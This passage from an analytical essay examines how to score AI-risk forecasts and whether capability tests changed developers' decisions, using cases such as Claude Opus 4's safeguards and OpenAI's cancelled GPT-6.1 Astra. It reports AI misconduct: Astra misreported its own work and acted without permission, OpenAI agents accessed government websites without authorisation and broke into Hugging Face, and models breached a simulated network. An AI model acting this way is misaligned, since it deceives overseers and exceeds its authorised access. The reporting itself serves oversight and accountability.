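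Evaluators can also ask forecasters to choose the question. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) studies how to get an expert to report only the outcomes that matter to a decision. For example, when a company is deciding whether to replace its old software, the expert can merge "exceeds target" and "meets target" if separating them would not change the choice.

### Scoring against other forecasters

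Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could later be checked, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group expected a Brier score, another expected to be compared with a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third expected no score. On a scale where lower is better, the median participant got −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no scoring. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

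On a second measure, which used five percentiles of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). That measure is a poor test of how people judge unlikely outcomes, because it rewards someone who gives the same number for all five percentiles. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the small probabilities that matter most for AI risk.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, they underestimated deaths in 2020. Their combined median forecast, made in August of that year, was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies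 found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders studied were often less strict.

Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%. Forecasters may adjust for a bias they expect in the other group, or they may all settle on an easy answer. Friends in different groups can also collude. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people with strong track records, keeping teams anonymous and judging the reasons people give for their forecasts.

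Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, so a forecaster who knows something that group doesn't will score better by leaving it out. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Private information is a harder problem for AI forecasts, because 50 outsiders have almost no chance of finding an AI company's unpublished test result, which may be the most useful evidence.

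*Carroll Mechanisms* adds that markets which settle themselves without an outcome elicit truthful reports only if traders start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. People who forecast AI risk don't meet this condition. If organisers scored the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration against the sceptics, those participants would score best by reporting the sceptics' median of 0.12% instead of their own estimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend the method for existential risks, arguing that even modest gains in information would be very valuable. The method may well encourage more careful work, but the choice of panel can determine the answer.

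### Nearer-term indicators and near misses

Evaluators can also score questions that will settle soon and hope that accuracy on them carries over to questions that can't be scored. Results from the 2022 existential risk tournament have so far given little support for this. One reason short-term results may mislead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, is that simple rules such as "no change" did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, a forecaster who ignores rare dangers will score well until one occurs.

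The tournament had also settled too few questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that this takes about 100 questions, and the tournament had settled 38. Even an indicator that forecasters predict well can fail if it has little to do with the harm. The virology test, for example, was a poor guide to what beginners could do in a laboratory.

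Near misses are closer to the harm itself. In medicine, Ellis and colleagues propose looking for the moment when a patient enters a "risk state", whether or not treatment then prevents death. The equivalent for AI might be an attack that police stopped after a model had given the attacker working help. If 40 such attacks were stopped each year and two succeeded, forecasters would have many more events to predict.

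The weakness is in converting near misses to harm. If one in 20 such attempts would normally succeed, 40 of them imply two attacks, but if only one in 200 would succeed, they imply 0.2. A rise in near misses could also mean that companies are getting better at detecting them. Ellis and colleagues present the risk state as a proposal and want randomised trials to show which patients benefit from early treatment.

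### Two events in 200 cases

Suppose evaluators have forecasts for 200 releases and observe every outcome. Two of the releases led to attacks. The forecaster warned about one of those two and about 20 of the 198 harmless releases, so the hit rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is about 10%.

The false alarm rate is fairly well measured, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 15%, but the interval for the hit rate runs from 1.3% to 98.7%, which rules out almost nothing. If the true hit rate is h and the two attacks are independent, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − h)². That chance is 2.5% when h is 1.3%, which gives the lower limit, and the upper limit follows by symmetry. Catching both attacks would only show that the hit rate was probably above 16%, and missing both would only show that it was probably below 84%.

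The value curve inherits this uncertainty. The table uses the formula for relative economic value, with the base rate fixed at 1% and the false alarm rate at its measured value:

| Cost-loss ratio | Value if the hit rate is 1.3% | Value at the measured 50% | Value if the hit rate is 98.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −109% | −11% | 87% |
| 1% | −9% | 40% | 89% |
| 2% | −19% | 30% | 78% |
| 5% | −51% | −3% | 46% |

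At every ratio in the table, the forecasts could be very useful or worse than having no forecasts. The true uncertainty is even greater, because two events in 200 are consistent with a base rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. Evaluators would need about 96 attacks to measure a hit rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, which would take about 9,600 releases at a base rate of 1%.

Acting on a single warning can also change a forecaster's measured hit rate. If the developer had acted on the one correct warning and prevented the attack, the evaluators would have recorded 21 false alarms and one event, which the forecaster missed. The hit rate would have fallen from 50% to zero because the correct warning would have been counted as a false alarm.

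## Checking whether forecasts and tests changed what was done

When a developer acts on a warning and no attack follows, outsiders may never learn whether the warning was right. They can still ask whether it changed what the developer did. Four questions help to answer that for any forecast or test:

1. Did the decision maker say in advance what each result would lead to?
2. Could the result have come out differently?
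3. Did the action follow?
4. Would the decision maker have done the same anyway?

If the first three answers are yes and the last is no, the result changed the decision.

The first question stops people who have seen a result from doing what they prefer and calling it a response. Ziosi and colleagues note that in standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any risks. The second question rules out tests that every model would pass or every model would fail. The fourth is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that didn't happen. The best evidence is a plan the decision maker wrote down before seeing the result.

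The questions are about whether a forecast or test changed a decision, not whether the change was beneficial. If a faulty test led a company to hold back a harmless model, the answers would be the same as for a good test.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter standard than it had used for any earlier model. The standard is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added filters that block help with biological weapons and tightened security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

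Anthropic had tied this action to its tests in advance. When it announced the safeguards, the company said its policy required the stricter standard for any model that reached the threshold. The policy also required that standard for any model the company had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, so an uncertain test result was enough to require it.

Anthropic said it was applying the safeguards as a precaution and had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post that accuses the company of changing an earlier promise, one reader asked whether this wording meant Anthropic had not technically broken the promise. Outsiders can't easily hold a company to a rule if they don't know whether a model has triggered it.

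The tests could have come out differently. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation as Opus 4, improved only modestly on the relevant tests and did not approach the threshold. Opus 4 did much better, and some outside red teams found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. An even more alarming result would have required Level 4 protections, but Anthropic ruled out the need for them.

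Anthropic took the action, but it probably would have done so anyway. According to the same report, after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to protect its next top model even if it had not yet established the need. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary and to get practice running them. The plan therefore changed mostly because of older evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and staff expected future models to come close to the threshold soon.

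The announcement dates the decision slightly differently, to the period leading up to the release of Opus 4, when staff may already have seen early results for that model. A dated internal memo would show how much those results influenced the decision.

Preparing early also makes a later test less likely to change the decision. Suppose that filters cost $15 million to build and $5 million to run, and would prevent a $1 billion loss. The company should build them if the risk of that loss is above 2%. Once it has spent the $15 million, it should run them if the risk is above 0.5%. A test that lowered the risk from 3% to 1% would have saved the company $20 million if it had come before the filters were built, but would not change the decision afterwards. Early preparation can still be the right choice if waiting for the test would leave the model unprotected for months.

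Later tests of Opus 4 could still have changed what Anthropic did, since it planned to keep evaluating the model and said it might remove the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch within days or weeks. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than the previous model on two measures of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

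OpenAI had at least part of a rule in place. Its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said of the release decision that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders would need the bar's exact level and the date OpenAI set it to know whether the company chose it before or after seeing the results.

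A model could evidently pass. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold a model back. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

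The tests are still the best explanation for why OpenAI cancelled this model. Cancelling it meant giving up a more capable product just before launch, and the company released another model two months later. The political pressure may have lowered the level of risk the company would accept. For example, if the tests put the chance of serious harm at 4%, a company that accepted up to 6.7% in June but only 3% in September would have released the model in June and cancelled it in September. Both the tests and the pressure would then have been necessary for the decision.

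Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A regulator with the power to see internal plans could at least find out which considerations decided it.

### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 are harder to attribute, because an incident and a test result came close together. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI writes in its account of the path to Astra's release that it paused some training for two weeks after that incident to make its systems more secure, and held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned run would wait while smaller ones provided more evidence of alignment. OpenAI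 restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI's evaluations could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, so the company separately paused the internal work that did not meet its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was also expanding its testing. An auditor could reasonably credit the evaluations with these measures, but should attribute the two-week pause in training to the break-in.

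Anthropic's behaviour gives a rough idea of what might have happened otherwise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Growing capabilities alone therefore did not force every leading company to pause. The comparison is weak because the two companies had different models and safeguards, and only OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

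Sometimes ordinary use reveals a problem that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that the company trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. Crediting the original tests with the pause would overstate their value.

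### A cyber test that came after the rating

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. With their safeguards off, both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no planted way in, but it also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

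The result could have come out differently, since an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. But the published result can't have caused the original rating, because Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) had already reported the "Critical" designation on 3 September, and OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The institute could have influenced that decision only if it had given OpenAI earlier results in private.

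Astra's rating would probably not have changed even if it had failed the test. Suppose OpenAI was 90% sure that Astra had these abilities, and that 80% of models with them pass the test and no models without them do. If Astra had failed to break in, the probability would have fallen to 64%. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out the danger, perhaps at a probability of 2% or more, should still have kept its safeguards. If OpenAI had been only 20% sure at the start, a failure would have lowered the probability to 4.8%, which is still above that threshold.

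The test may have been more useful to people other than the developer. For instance, a bank that suspected OpenAI of exaggerating its model's abilities now has independent evidence to justify spending more on its defences. An audit of the test's value should therefore cover every decision the result could reasonably affect, not only the developer's.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research by either observing or expecting a doubled rate of progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

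Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup. The estimate is close to what the policy would count as an observed doubling, although performance on well-specified tasks is only one measure of progress.

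Anthropic had written down the threshold in advance, and METR's estimate could have come out lower. But outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could speed up other developers. Anthropic's expectation is even harder to check than METR's estimate, because nobody will be able to show later that it was wrong unless the company gives a probability and a date.

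On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It came soon after the company met the threshold, but the timing alone doesn't show that meeting the threshold led to the delay.

It is also unclear whether METR's work changed Anthropic's conclusion. METR said in November that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This criticism may have led staff to reconsider, but they may also have reached the same view on their own, or lawyers may have wanted the risk disclosed before the company sold shares. A draft of the filing from before METR's assessment would help separate these explanations.

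### The 2026 dispute over funding for forecasting

There is even less public evidence about whether forecasts changed decisions. In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argued that philanthropists should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good, had put nearly $100 million into it. They could cite results from other causes they support, such as hens living outside cages or about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. The critic saw no comparable evidence that forecasts had led to better decisions, and thought people kept funding forecasting because it is fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

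The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards that more capable models require. The institute had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at government agencies. Most of the details were confidential, but one public example was a grant programme for better AI benchmarks, which the institute's 2022 tournament had partly inspired. The reply also listed citations in major reports and newspapers.

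A lack of public examples is weak evidence against forecasting in companies and security agencies, where successes would often be secret. It is stronger evidence among effective altruist groups, which have less need for secrecy. A former UK Treasury adviser who now runs a forecasting organisation observed that even these groups seldom use forecasts in their own grants and plans, though there are exceptions, such as an animal welfare fund that forecasts the outcomes of its grants.

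The critic's standard is also demanding, because a better decision about a rare risk may have no visible result that people can count, as they can count hens outside cages. The institute's head compared its work to that of think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are also hard to trace. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any of these organisations are worth the money.

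In the earlier calculation for biological risk, a laboratory trial was worth $300 million to a government considering a $1 billion safeguard. Spending $100 million on forecasting would pay for itself if it had a one in three chance of improving one decision by that much. But someone could make a similar calculation for almost any project, and the critic objected that people are bad at estimating small chances of large benefits. We have to estimate that probability from cases where someone has checked what the forecasts changed.

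### What would count as evidence

There isn't yet enough public evidence to answer any of the four questions for the claim about scaling policies. Outsiders don't know which forecasts the companies saw, what they had planned beforehand or which passages they changed. One sceptical reader thought the companies would have behaved the same way without the institute. The reader also worried that its advice might have made the policies worse, because superforecasters tend to give low estimates of extinction risk.

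More is known about the benchmark programme. The tournament's forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and they did not think progress on those benchmarks would settle disagreements about AI's effects. If they had expected the benchmarks to stay hard for decades, new ones would have seemed less urgent. The funder launched the programme, and its public description cites the tournament. However, there is no public sign that the funder said in advance how it would use the forecasts, and it might have launched the programme without them, since anyone following AI could see scores rising.

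Participants had underestimated AI, but this error didn't hurt this decision, because more accurate forecasts would have made the case for new benchmarks even stronger.

A citation shows that an author thought a forecast worth mentioning, but not that the author read it before forming a view or that anyone who read the report acted differently. Many writers cite work that supports what they already planned to say. Investigators can use citations to find decisions to examine, but they then have to compare drafts or plans from before and after the forecast. A change of plan that the decision maker attributes to the forecast is much better evidence of its influence than many citations.

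The institute has shared confidential case studies with its funders and asked them to judge the benefits. Funders can see evidence the public can't, but they have an interest in concluding that their grants worked. A reviewer with no stake could read the same documents and publish only a verdict on each of the four questions.

A grantmaker could collect better evidence in future by recording its decision on each of 200 proposals before seeing any forecasts, then deciding again after reading them. If it changed 20 decisions, that would suggest the forecasts had influenced about 10% of its decisions. But it might have changed some of those on a second look anyway, so it should also reconsider some proposals without forecasts to estimate how often that happens.

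Showing that decisions improved would take much more data. Suppose a funder gives forecasts to a randomly chosen half of its grant officers, and this raises the share of grants that succeed from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the funder would need about 1,560 grants in each half. One researcher in the debate knew of no such randomised trials, but was working on one.

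### Why decision makers ignore forecasts

The most detailed account of why forecasts go unused comes from the founder of a company that has run prediction markets inside organisations since 2006. The company had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. According to the founder, those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because senior managers didn't use the results, and none cancelled because the forecasts were too inaccurate. Acting on a forecast could mean admitting a mistake, giving up authority or losing some control over a decision.

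This is valuable experience, but the founder sells forecasting software and so has a reason to blame the customers. Clients may also give polite explanations when they cancel a contract.

The former Treasury adviser put more of the blame on forecasters. They spend weeks on the exact wording of a question, while officials are often unsure which risks to look at. If a paper for a minister contains a bare percentage, senior staff may send it back as too technical. Officials also care little whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. In the adviser's experience, forecasts help most when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why.

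That benefit doesn't depend on the accuracy of either forecast. If the discussion reveals that one forecaster has misunderstood the plan, the decision can improve before anyone knows the outcome. A Brier score wouldn't measure this improvement, but comparing the plan before and after the meeting could show it.

### When the plan stays the same

Forecasts can leave a plan unchanged for very different reasons. The regulator in an earlier example had a threshold of 2% and thought the risk was 1%, so it planned not to require a safeguard. In each row below, it keeps to that plan:

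| | Estimates the forecast could have led to | Estimate it did lead to | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast had no value | 0.8% or 1.8% | 1.8% | Ask a different question |
| The regulator ignored a valuable forecast | 0.5% or 3% | 3% | Change how the regulator makes decisions |
| A valuable forecast confirmed the plan | 0.5% or 3% | 0.5% | None |

With the costs in that example, ignoring the 3% estimate loses an expected $50 million. The forecast that confirmed the plan was worth $10 million in advance, so the regulator was right to pay for it if it cost less than that, even though it didn't change the plan.

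A funder who sees only that the regulator did nothing might cancel all three forecasts. To tell them apart, the funder needs to know the regulator's threshold and which answers were possible. Most accounts of ignored forecasts, including the software founder's, omit this information. A manager may disregard an accurate forecast that a product will be late because the company would launch it late anyway. The forecast would then have no value for that decision, and a more open-minded manager would have done the same.

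The two practitioners may therefore be describing different problems. Better questions would help if forecasters are answering ones that officials have not asked. But if managers reject useful answers because they find them embarrassing, it is more promising for leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will change their decision, as the founder suggests.

### A record to complete before each test

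A developer or regulator could make that agreement by filling in one page before it orders a test. This example uses the regulator with a 1.5% threshold and the invented test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision, decision maker and deadline | Whether to require a safeguard on a new model; the regulator's director; 1 March |
| Policy that applies | The regulator's rules on cyber risk |
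| Plan if there is no test | Require the safeguard |
| Current estimate of the risk | 10% |
| Threshold for acting | 1.5% |
| Result that would change the plan | Clean results from two independent tests, which would lower the risk to 0.5% |
| Other things that could change the plan | A serious attack; a new law |
| After the test | The result, the action taken and the reasons for any departure from the plan |

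Filling in the sixth entry would show the regulator that a single test is a waste of money, because one clean result would leave the risk at 2.4%, still high enough to justify the safeguard. Two tests have about a 73% chance of both coming back clean. They are worth about $21 million before subtracting their price, using the earlier figures of $45 million for the safeguard and $3 billion for the loss it would prevent.

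The name of the policy matters because a company may have more than one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for models covered by the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a result could require action under one but not the other.

Companies may soon have to produce much longer documents anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would become "safety cases", detailed, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The one-page record could go at the front to show readers which results would stop the run.

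A developer could still cheat by choosing a pass mark after seeing early results. To prevent this, it should give a dated copy to a regulator or an outside auditor before the first test begins. The copy can stay confidential until the decision has been made, and the auditor can then publish the answers to the four questions without revealing how the model works. Forecasting organisations with confidential clients could use the same arrangement.
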